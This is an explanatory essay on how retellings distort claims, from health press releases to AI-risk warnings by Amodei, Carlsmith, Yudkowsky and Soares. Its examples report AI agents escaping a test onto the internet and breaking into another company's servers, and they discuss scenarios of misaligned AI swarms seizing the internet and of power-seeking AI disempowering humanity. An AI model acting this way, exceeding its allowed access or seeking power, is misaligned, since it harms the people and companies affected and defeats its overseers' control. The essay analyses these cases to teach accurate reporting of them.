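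Coding each set of paper, release and news stories took three to four hours, or at least 1,400 hours for the whole collection. Two coders independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.88.

Although the coders agreed closely, they were recording differences that many readers do not notice. Later research showed that readers do not consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". If a newspaper changed "is associated with" to "might increase", coders using the original scheme would record an exaggeration, but readers might believe the same thing after reading either version.

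In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) therefore merged the weaker phrases into a single category. They counted only "can cause" and outright causal claims, which readers do recognise as stronger, as overstatements. A reanalysis of the 2011 press releases using a similar definition gave a rate of 19%, compared with the original 33%. The press releases were the same, so this large drop came from changes in method, of which the definition was only one.

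The researchers ran the follow-up mainly to see whether universities had become more careful after the 2014 paper attracted wide attention. They compared press releases from January to June 2014, before the paper came out, with those from the same months of 2015. They removed references to the dates so that coders wouldn't favour one year. They also excluded studies whose papers already made causal claims, which left 98 press releases.

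The rate of overstatement in releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few releases, with 95% confidence intervals of 16% to 45% and 6% to 25%. The fall in news stories, from 30% to 20%, could easily have been due to chance. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge that 2014 may have been a bad year, and the 19% for 2011 gives that some support. However, the link between releases and news was as strong as before. Across both years, 69% of news stories overstated a cause when the release had done so, compared with 16% when it had not.

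The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news failed to replicate in a partly overlapping sample from 2014 and 2015. Bratton and colleagues think exaggerated advice is hard to define, because a paper for doctors and a news story for patients may properly advise different things. Anyone citing the 2014 study as a finding about exaggeration in general should rely mainly on its results for causal claims.

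### Four ways a finding can change

A retelling can make a claim stronger in one respect and weaker in another. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting among adolescents. The retelling was that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. This changed a correlation into a causal claim and broadened fathers to parents, but the word "could" made the claim less certain than the original.

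The researchers coded four characteristics separately to capture such mixtures. Causality is whether a text describes a cause, a correlation, the absence of a relation, or none of these. Certainty is how confidently the text states the finding. Generality is how broadly the finding applies, and sensationalism is how far the wording seeks an emotional reaction. The sample contained 800 pairs of findings from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science. Each pair matched a sentence from a paper with one from a news article or tweet.

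The coders were online workers with at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject. In pilot studies they judged all four characteristics at once and agreed very little, so the researchers had them judge one at a time. For sensationalism, the coders saw four findings together and picked the most and least sensational. People often find such comparisons easier than giving each text a score.

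Of the reports, 54% changed the causal relation, 60% changed the level of certainty, and 49% were more general than the paper. The first two figures combine changes in both directions. Only 14% of news reports and 12% of tweets presented a correlation, or an explicit denial of any relation, as causal. About 33% of reports made the finding more certain, so roughly 27% must have made it less certain, and popular writers evidently add hedges as well as drop them.

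Tweets generalised more often than news did (67% against 43%), and more of them were markedly more sensational than the paper (51% against 40%). Tweets and news hardly differed on causality and certainty.

There are two reasons to treat these rates as high estimates. The researchers excluded pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so the sample leaves out many of the most faithful reports. And the coders often disagreed, with an average kappa of about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality.

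Low agreement matters here because the coders judged each sentence separately for causality and certainty, so a mistake about either sentence can make an unchanged pair look different. If labels for causality were right 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three categories, about 35% of the pairs would receive different labels even if every report matched its paper exactly. Wührl and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to reliable coders, but they can't have removed it entirely. The study is better evidence of how reports differ from papers than of how often each change occurs.

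### Claims that grow broader

Tying each category to grammar can improve agreement among coders. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) look for three features that can make a conclusion broader than the evidence behind it.

Three kinds of wording in a summary can overstate a study's findings. The first is a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". "Children like sweets", for example, could mean that some, most or all children like them. The second is the present tense. "The treatment reduced pain" describes the people in a study, whereas "the treatment reduces pain" suggests that it will work for others now. The third is a recommendation, such as saying that doctors should prescribe a therapy when the paper found only that patients benefited from it.

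Two researchers coded each text, and a third, who did not know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Coders can agree much more easily on whether a verb is in the present tense than on whether a sentence sounds certain.

Peters and Chin-Yee mainly tested AI-written summaries, but they also examined human ones by comparing 100 medical articles with their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. Skilled writers can evidently shorten a medical article a great deal without widening its claims. This result may not hold for journalists, since the *Journal Watch* writers know the subject, have expert readers and have little reason to make a study sound exciting.

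The scheme records only whether a text contains at least one broad conclusion, so it misses any that a summary adds when the original abstract already has one. In another part of the study, 54% of the 200 abstracts had at least one.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the evidence sometimes justifies a broad conclusion, and that generic statements can make science easier to follow. They still count a summary's conclusion as an overgeneralisation if it is broader than anything in the original, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the original said.

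### What carries over to AI risk

Some of these methods work unchanged for AI risk arguments. A checker can pair an explainer with its source, write down the coding rules before reading, and use the source as the baseline whether or not it is correct. It also helps to follow a claim through each retelling, as Sumner and colleagues did. Raw Story retold an Axios article about Anthropic researchers' posts, and a reader who compared only the posts and the Raw Story article could not tell which outlet had introduced a change.

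The test for generic statements also works well. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems will encounter inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways. "AI systems seek power" omits the "some", the deployment and the inputs, and two coders would easily agree on how to code it.

The causal scale needs more work because its lower half depends on the difference between correlation and causation, which has no obvious counterpart in a debate about events that have not happened. A scale for AI risk would need to rank how likely an author thinks something is, from barely possible to almost certain. Testing the ranking on readers first would be sensible, given what happened with "might" and "linked to". One reader may take "AI could kill everyone" as a remote possibility and another as a serious prediction.

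The larger difficulty is that all these schemes compare single findings, while an AI risk argument is a chain of steps. Suppose an author argues in six steps and thinks each is 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. An explainer could accurately call each step "probable" but badly misrepresent the author by calling the final catastrophe probable too, since the author's figures give it a probability of only about 26% (0.8⁶). The coder has to compare how the steps combine as well as how strongly the explainer states each one.

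None of the schemes has a category for dropping an "if" from a claim. The fifth level of Sumner and colleagues' scale, "conditional causal", covers claims with "might", not claims that depend on something else happening first. Their three rankings wouldn't detect an invented motive either. A story that said AI systems will take power out of hatred could get the same strength score as one that left out the hatred.

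Forecasts pose a similar problem. A story that changed Carlsmith's "by 2070" to "in 2070" would not make his claim broader or more emotional, and many coders would rate the two versions as equally certain. Chang's coders did check dates, but these dates concerned completed research, such as the year a paper came out and when its authors collected their data. A scheme for AI risk would need to record both the date and whether it is a deadline, a central estimate or just the end of the period under discussion.

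In Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme, the past tense is the cautious choice because it limits a result to the people in the study. In summaries of thought experiments, the important difference is between "would" and "did", because the past tense can make an imagined event sound real. For example, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that supplies one of two towns with electricity. A retelling such as "an AI system left a town without power" would present his invented example as news.

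Accuracy coding also depends on which parts of a text coders read. The title and first two sentences are a reasonable guide to a press release, but a coder who checked only a quoted passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* would miss the hedge Amodei placed near the start.

Finally, Sumner's team counted only exaggeration, which suits a study of health publicity. A critic of AI risk arguments may be more inclined to make them sound weaker or sillier than they are, and coding only for inflated claims would miss this. The other two teams recorded changes in both directions, and a fair comparison of advocates with critics would require the same.

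## Dropped hedges

When a doctor writes that a drug "may help some patients," "may" leaves open whether the drug works at all, and "some" leaves open how many people it works for. A journalist could drop either word and keep the other, so checking a retelling means asking what each hedge limited and whether that limit is still there.

### What hedges limit

Five kinds of hedge matter most in arguments about AI risk.

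| What the hedge limits | With the hedge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI systems could escape human control | AI systems will escape human control |
| Probability | There is a 10% chance of catastrophe | There will be a catastrophe |
| Ability | The system is capable of copying itself | The system copies itself |
| Scope | Some AI systems seek power | AI systems seek power |
| Ownership | My worry is that companies are moving too fast | Companies are moving too fast |

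Readers learn more from a probability than from a statement that something could happen. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026). Reporting that Hubinger thinks AI "could" wipe out humanity would be accurate, but the same word would fit someone who put the chance at 0.1%. Attributing a figure to someone who said only "could" is worse, because it invents an estimate.

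An AI system that can copy itself when told to may never do so unprompted. The word "could" is ambiguous between ability and tendency, since "the system could copy itself" may mean either that it is able to copy itself or that it might actually do so.

Ownership hedges show whose view a claim is and how firmly they hold it. "I worry" commits a speaker to less than "I predict", since people worry about plane crashes they don't expect. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people express doubt, notes that verbs such as "believe" and "suspect" need a person as their subject, whereas "could" and "will" describe the world. Cutting "I suspect that" from "I suspect that it could happen" keeps the "could" but turns a report of someone's state of mind into a claim about events.

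Counting hedging words is a poor way to measure how certain a finding sounds. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate how certain each scientific finding sounded on a six-point scale. The ratings correlated at only 0.55 with the number of hedging words, so the count accounted for about 30% of the variation. One sentence in their collection clearly expressed doubt by calling for further research into whether a relationship was causal, but it contained no word from their list of hedges.

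### One sentence and its headlines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei considered a swarm of more capable but similarly misaligned agents. He worried that "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

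The sentence has an ownership hedge ("my worry"), a possibility hedge ("could") and an ability hedge ("capable of"). The word "such" limits the claim to swarms that are both more powerful than the one in July and about as misaligned. Amodei also gives a range of 6 to 12 months rather than a date.

News outlets retold the sentence almost at once. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) has the closest version. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) was a two-sentence breaking news item on Axios. TechSpot ran its story two days later. *AI Will Take Over The Internet In 12 Months* (Kumar, 2026) appeared on Gulte, an Indian film and politics site.

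| Version | Whose view | Possibility | Ability | Which swarm | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "My worry" | "Could" | "Capable of" | More capable than July's, similarly misaligned | 6 to 12 months |
| Associated Press | "Warned" | Kept | Kept | One that AI leads | 6 to 12 months, without a slowdown |
| Berkowitz | "Cautioning" | Kept | Dropped | "Rogue" agents | "As little as six months" |
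| TechSpot | "Says" | Kept | Dropped | An "AI-powered botnet swarm" | "Just" 6 to 12 months |
| Kumar, article | "Warned" | Kept | Dropped | "Smart AI systems" | 6 to 12 months, if companies keep rushing |
| Kumar, headline | "Anthropic CEO" | Changed to "will" | Dropped | "AI" | 12 months |

The Associated Press version is faithful. It ties the danger to the industry's failure to slow down, and Amodei said he was worried because development was accelerating. TechSpot's article is nearly as faithful. It drops "capable of", but this does limited harm because it keeps "could", which can still express ability.

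Berkowitz kept the "could" but gave only the early end of the range. Six months is within Amodei's range, but readers couldn't tell that it extended to a year. Teigen observes that stating one end of a range steers people's attention, so that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" a shortfall. "As little as six months" similarly makes the danger sound close. The full range, "in six to 12 months", is shorter, so brevity doesn't excuse leaving out the later end.

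Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gave the full range in a VentureBeat headline but only "within half a year" in the opening paragraph. Franzen described the scope better than the others, though, writing of "a more capable version of the AI swarm" that had attacked Hugging Face.

Even an exact quotation can lose a claim's scope. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* both quote the clause about "such a swarm" word for word, but omit the earlier sentence that "such" refers to. TechRadar inserted "[of agents]" to explain it, so a reader would think Amodei meant any swarm of agents, misaligned or not.

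Three days after the essay, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) gave the full range but called the worry a "prediction". The difference will matter if nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027, because a prediction that AI would do so will then have failed. That outcome would not refute the worry that a certain kind of swarm could be capable of it, since such a swarm might never exist, or might have the ability and not use it.

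The Gulte headline is the clearest distortion because it turns a possibility into a certainty. Anyone who remembers it in late 2027 may conclude that Amodei was wrong about something he never said. Kumar's article includes the "could", the range and a condition, so the headline misrepresents the article as well as the essay.

The hedges also make Amodei's claim hard to test, and critics can fairly say so. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that the idea of a malicious swarm was "far-fetched" and objected to scenarios presented without an explanation of how the world would get there. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Both objections apply to the sentence as Amodei wrote it, so neither critic has to replace it with the "will" version.

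### Whether reporters usually remove hedges

The Gulte headline fits a common complaint that journalists make tentative claims sound certain, but larger comparisons support it less clearly. Wührl and colleagues found that about a third of reports made a finding sound more certain and roughly a quarter made it sound less certain.

Pei and Jurgens trained a language model on their readers' ratings and used it to compare 6,586 findings in scientific abstracts with news reports of the same findings. On average, the news reports stated the findings with less certainty, even after the researchers controlled for research field and other differences.

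Part of the reason is that journalists round numbers. A reporter who changes "253 people" to "roughly 250" makes the number less certain without casting doubt on the conclusion. Journalists were also more likely to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". The method may exaggerate this result, because the software kept only the words after verbs such as "find" or "conclude" and so discarded the part of the sentence where a reporter would normally say how sure the researchers were.

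In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) compared news stories with full papers, not just abstracts, using 1.1 million matched findings from about 27,000 stories and 12,000 papers. Journalists again played down findings from abstracts, but they overstated findings from the sections where scientists discuss the limitations of their work.

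Journalists may produce both results by reporting everything with about the same moderate confidence. Scientists tend to write abstracts boldly and limitations sections cautiously, so such reports would sound less certain than the abstract and more certain than the limitations section. Pei and Jurgens provide some support for this, finding that the certainty of abstracts varied with the journal and the number of authors, but the certainty of news reports hardly did. Wright and colleagues accept that scientists may simply write differently in different parts of a paper. Both teams also relied on software whose certainty ratings matched human readers' ratings only moderately well.

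If this explanation is right, reporters will tend to overstate AI warnings, because a sentence like Amodei's has as many hedges as a typical limitations section. This prediction is a guess, since both studies covered only scientific papers.

Wright and colleagues also found that general news outlets changed findings more than press releases or science and technology outlets did. On Twitter, posts from verified accounts and accounts with more followers differed more from the paper than other posts did. The versions that reach the most people may therefore be among the least exact.

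### Leaving out "some"

Scope hedges are easy to drop because the sentence still sounds natural without them. "Some AI systems seek power" becomes the generic statement "AI systems seek power".

Specialists and the public read such statements differently. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees. Each finding was phrased as a generic statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

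Overall, the generic version scored about 0.3 points higher than the hedged one. Laypeople also interpreted generic statements more broadly than specialists did. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than having an advanced degree. Two AI chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, interpreted generic statements even more broadly than laypeople did.

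These gaps are modest, but they point to a likely misunderstanding about AI. A researcher who writes "AI systems seek power" for colleagues may expect them to add the missing "some" and "under certain conditions". A journalist who copies the sentence passes it to readers who probably won't add them, and an economist or lawyer who quotes it in a policy paper may do the same.

Putting "some" back helps a little. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that people rated generic health headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with "some", but found no such difference between generic and past-tense headlines. Peters and colleagues found that the past tense led people to interpret claims more narrowly, but the effect was stronger among scientists. Writers addressing the public should therefore use "some" rather than rely on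 the past tense.

### How people read "could"

Readers may misinterpret an author's "could" even when a simplified version keeps it. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports on an online quiz about such phrases with more than 5,000 participants. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40% to 50% chance.

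Other research has found the same for more familiar terms. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of how people translate such words into numbers, reports averages of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely", with wide variation around both. Teigen cites research in which people's readings of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%, and notes that people underestimate how much their readings differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely" in a table, but its reports also repeatedly use "can" and "could", which are not in the table.

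Juanchich describes an "extremity effect" when outcomes vary in size. People completing a sentence about what is "possible" most often choose the lowest or highest value on offer. This suggests reading Amodei's figure of "potentially" hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as the top of a range, not the loss he expects.

A reteller who keeps "could" doesn't cause this confusion, because the original is just as ambiguous. On this evidence, changing "could" to "might" is also harmless, but changing it to "is likely to" distorts the claim. If the author gave a number, quoting it is the best way to help readers.

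### "Half of AI researchers"

People can repeat a statistic's number accurately and still drop its hedges. In their widely shared 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from an inability to control AI.

The claim came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered it said 10% or higher.

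The talk kept the probability but attributed it to AI researchers in general instead of the people who answered. It also dropped disempowerment, which people could survive.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in April 2023 and pointed out that only 162 people had answered that question. Half of that is 81 people. The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small sample. A random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but the researchers who ignored the survey may have been more or less worried than those who replied, and a larger sample would not show which.

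The estimate also depends on the question. AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about the chance of future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, and the median was 5%. Oddly, this is lower than the 10% for loss of control, which is just one of those routes. An advocate who quotes only the 10% and a critic who quotes only the 5% are both being selective.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. The medians for the two questions were again 5% and 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share may vary this much partly because people like round numbers. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. A person with a vague sense that the risk is "small but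 not negligible" might choose between 5% and 10% almost at random, but only the 10% answer counts toward the share.

A fair short version is "In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something as bad." The date matters because AI has changed so much since then that we can't infer from the survey what researchers believe now.

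### Hedges that weaken a firm warning

Writers can also add hedges that the source did not contain. Teigen describes doctors softening bad news by saying a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally can be misled. A reader who has never heard of an AI researcher is less likely to guess that a journalist has toned down the researcher's warning.

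Amodei hedged his worry about botnets but not his main recommendation, that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make AI more capable. A summary saying he suggested the industry might consider slowing down would be as unfaithful as the Gulte headline, though fewer people would probably object to it.

Smaller numbers can have the same effect. Eleven days after the essay was published, Ortutay (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Amodei had warned a botnet could cause "billions of dollars in damage". Amodei had written "hundreds of billions". The smaller figure is strictly true, but readers will assume that a reporter who knew of a much larger one would have used it.

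Attributing a claim to someone can also make a fact sound like an opinion. "Amodei believes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" would cast doubt on the break-in, but Ortutay reports that OpenAI itself disclosed it. Some security researchers dispute whether the break-in shows a "rogue" AI or just careless testing, so a reporter should state the break-in as fact and attribute either interpretation to whoever holds it.

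## Collapsed conditionals

Suppose an engineer writes that a bridge will collapse if a lorry heavier than 40 tonnes crosses it, and a local newspaper reports that the bridge will collapse. The newspaper has kept the engineer's confidence but changed the claim by dropping the condition. Writing "may collapse" would not fix this, because the engineer had no doubt about what such a lorry would do and gave no opinion on whether one would come.

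A dropped hedge leaves readers with the right claim, held too firmly. A collapsed conditional, where "if A, then B" becomes "B", leaves them with a different claim. In the notation of probability, the engineer gave P(B | A), the chance of a collapse if a heavy lorry comes, and the newspaper reported P(B), the chance of a collapse. They are related like this:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

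Suppose a heavy lorry would certainly bring the bridge down, but the bridge is otherwise safe. If the chance of such a lorry coming is 1%, the chance of a collapse is 1% rather than 100%. Newspaper readers who are told only that the bridge will collapse will want the council to close it, when a weight limit would do.

People who simplify warnings about AI tend to leave out three kinds of conditions: that the earlier steps of the argument hold, that developers build AI in a particular way, and that nobody acts to prevent the disaster.

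### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise, in brief | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable, planning AI systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
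| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is the product of all six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

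The middle column is easy to misquote. "Carlsmith sees a 40% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity" takes its number and wording from the fifth premise, but the 40% applies only to a future in which misaligned systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. By his figures, the chance of disempowerment by this route is about 5%, so the misquotation overstates it more than sevenfold. Quoting the 95% from the sixth premise as the chance of catastrophe would overstate the risk even more.

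An explainer can make the same mistake without numbers by listing the steps as if each were established: powerful systems will arrive, companies will want them, safe ones will be much harder to build, and so on. Readers will conclude that catastrophe follows, but Carlsmith's figures imply a 79% chance that at least one of the first three premises would turn out false.

The table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* restates his premises as flat assertions like these. One is that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future", and another is that misaligned power-seeking "will lead to permanent human disempowerment". This wording is harmless in the review, which lists the claims to weigh the evidence for them, but anyone who copied the list onto a slide would be presenting six open questions as predictions.

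Keeping the conditions also lets readers update the estimate, which they can't do if they are told only the 5% total. Someone who is now sure that the first two premises have come true can multiply Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four and get about 10%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so an explainer shouldn't present the six from 2021 as the basis for the higher total. He was also never very confident in his original 5%. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

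### Whether multiplying makes risks look too small

Some people who think the risk is much higher object to the multiplication itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

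Yudkowsky sees three errors in such estimates. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps can drive the overall probability as low as anyone likes.

A made-up case shows how much the first problem can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered separately has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the actual chance of disaster is about 27%, because if the first step happens, control is probably hard, which makes the later steps likely too. Given that all earlier steps have happened, the second step has an 82% chance and each later one about 90%.

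Carlsmith listed almost the same worries in his report and tried to check for them. His three-premise version has probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The check is weak because he tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions and had grown used to thinking in six steps.

Other people's estimates show that dividing the argument into steps doesn't force the answer to be low. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which gives 77% overall, whereas Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his own figures for Carlsmith's argument gave 3%, or perhaps 4% on reflection. Soares suspects that even his 77% is too low, partly because of the fallacy.

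The method also has defenders. Yudkowsky ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that such models make people think through the steps when they would otherwise have little to go on. He added elsewhere that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps.

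Splitting up a probability estimate can also exaggerate a danger. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, imagines estimating humanity's chance of surviving the next century one year at a time. Multiplying a seemingly reassuring 99% chance of survival for each year gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of extinction.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic. The objection is about whether people can estimate those probabilities well, which affects whether Carlsmith's 5% was right but not what he claimed. A critic who thinks he should have said 30% still has to report the 5% before arguing with it. Likewise, a summary that uses the six steps to make catastrophe sound remote should mention that Carlsmith called estimates of this kind "lower bounds", because catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

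### "Using anything remotely like current techniques"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to defeat all of humanity. The fuller version of the claim in the book is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

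The title keeps the condition that somebody builds it but leaves out how they build it. Someone who expects researchers to learn to predict reliably what an AI system will do could accept the full sentence and reject the title. *The title is reasonable*, a blog post defending the book, argues that critics who expect much better understanding may not disagree with the book's main claim at all. The post concedes that "current techniques" is slightly unclear, and takes it to mean methods that grow a system through opaque training, so that developers can't say with much confidence how powerful the next version will be. It is better for a reteller who finds the condition vague to quote it than to drop it.

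Reviewers and reporters have kept varying amounts of the sentence. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, quotes all of it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* calls extinction "the default outcome of building a superintelligence", without mentioning techniques. This omission is reasonable because the passage also summarises writing from 2005 to 2008, which can't have been about the techniques of 2025. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduces an interview with Soares using only "If we keep going down the path we're on", which is vague but makes clear that there are other paths.

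The headline of BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* replaces "if" with "once", so that only the timing seems to be in doubt. The article itself quotes the full conditional and reports that the book's authors would be surprised if superintelligence were more than 20 years away. That forecast doesn't justify "once", because they could be wrong about when or whether superintelligence will arrive and still be right about what it would do. Harms, who largely agrees with the book, separates its title claim from two others: that humanity may well build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. He notes that the authors call the title claim "an easy call" but don't say the same about whether AI will come soon.

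Authors sometimes drop the condition themselves when they speak. In the radio interview transcribed in WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Soares gave the book's title. NPR reporter Martin Kaste then invited listeners to look around and asked whether all this would really go away in a few years. Soares answered that it could be a couple of years or a dozen, and that "this around us is what's at stake". In that answer, only the words "at stake" suggest that anyone could still prevent the loss. In the written version of the story, published by Michigan Public (2025), the question is also what happens "when we make" an AI smarter than people.

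Yudkowsky has been blunter elsewhere. The New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) opens with the reporter recalling that, at their first meeting, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5%. That remark, as reported, has no condition, so a journalist can fairly repeat it without one. But it would be wrong to attribute it to the book, whose claim is conditional. When someone has said different things in different places, a writer summarizing their view needs to specify which statement they mean.

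Critics have also dropped the condition. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) restate the book's thesis as "if we build it, everyone will die", which keeps as much of the condition as the book's title does. But the essay, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, begins by saying that their own critics tell them their work "will destroy the world". Some critics may well have said this, but it doesn't follow from the book, which makes no prediction about a company that never builds a superintelligence.

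### Risk as a roll of the dice

A warning may also depend on people failing to act. "The town will flood unless it raises the sea wall" can be good advice even if the town never floods, because it may have raised the wall.

In November 2026, Amodei objected to picturing AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". His objection rests on conditions of this kind, including careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but says that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

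A single probability doesn't show how the risk depends on what developers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 2% if developers take care and 30% if they don't, and that both are equally likely. The overall chance is then 16%. A headline giving only that figure would be accurate, but readers would not learn that taking care makes disaster fifteen times less likely. They might well think of the outcome as a roll of the dice, a picture Amodei rejects.

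Reassuring versions can drop the condition just as easily. "Amodei thinks the risks are very small" leaves out the condition that people make the right choices, which makes him sound calm about a future he was warning against.

The same thing can happen to a critic's estimate. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Harms, who spoke with him to check each step, lists the figures behind that estimate: a 90% chance that people build AI that could seize power, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better alignment methods fail too, 40% that people don't catch the systems misbehaving and shut them down, and 80% that the systems can then defeat humanity.

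In two of those steps, the blogger assumed that people would do something about the danger. If nobody shut the systems down, his other figures would give 6.5%. If nobody produced better alignment methods either, they would give about 22%. A technology company that quoted the 2.6% as a reason to relax would be relying on precautions that he assumed other people would take. The blogger himself did not find the figure reassuring, and urged readers to consider jobs in AI alignment.

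Harms writes that he and his colleagues "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope". Their greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants companies to slow down and build AI carefully. Retellings that reduce both positions to "AI could kill everyone" hide their disagreement about how to prevent that.

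### When a condition can go unstated

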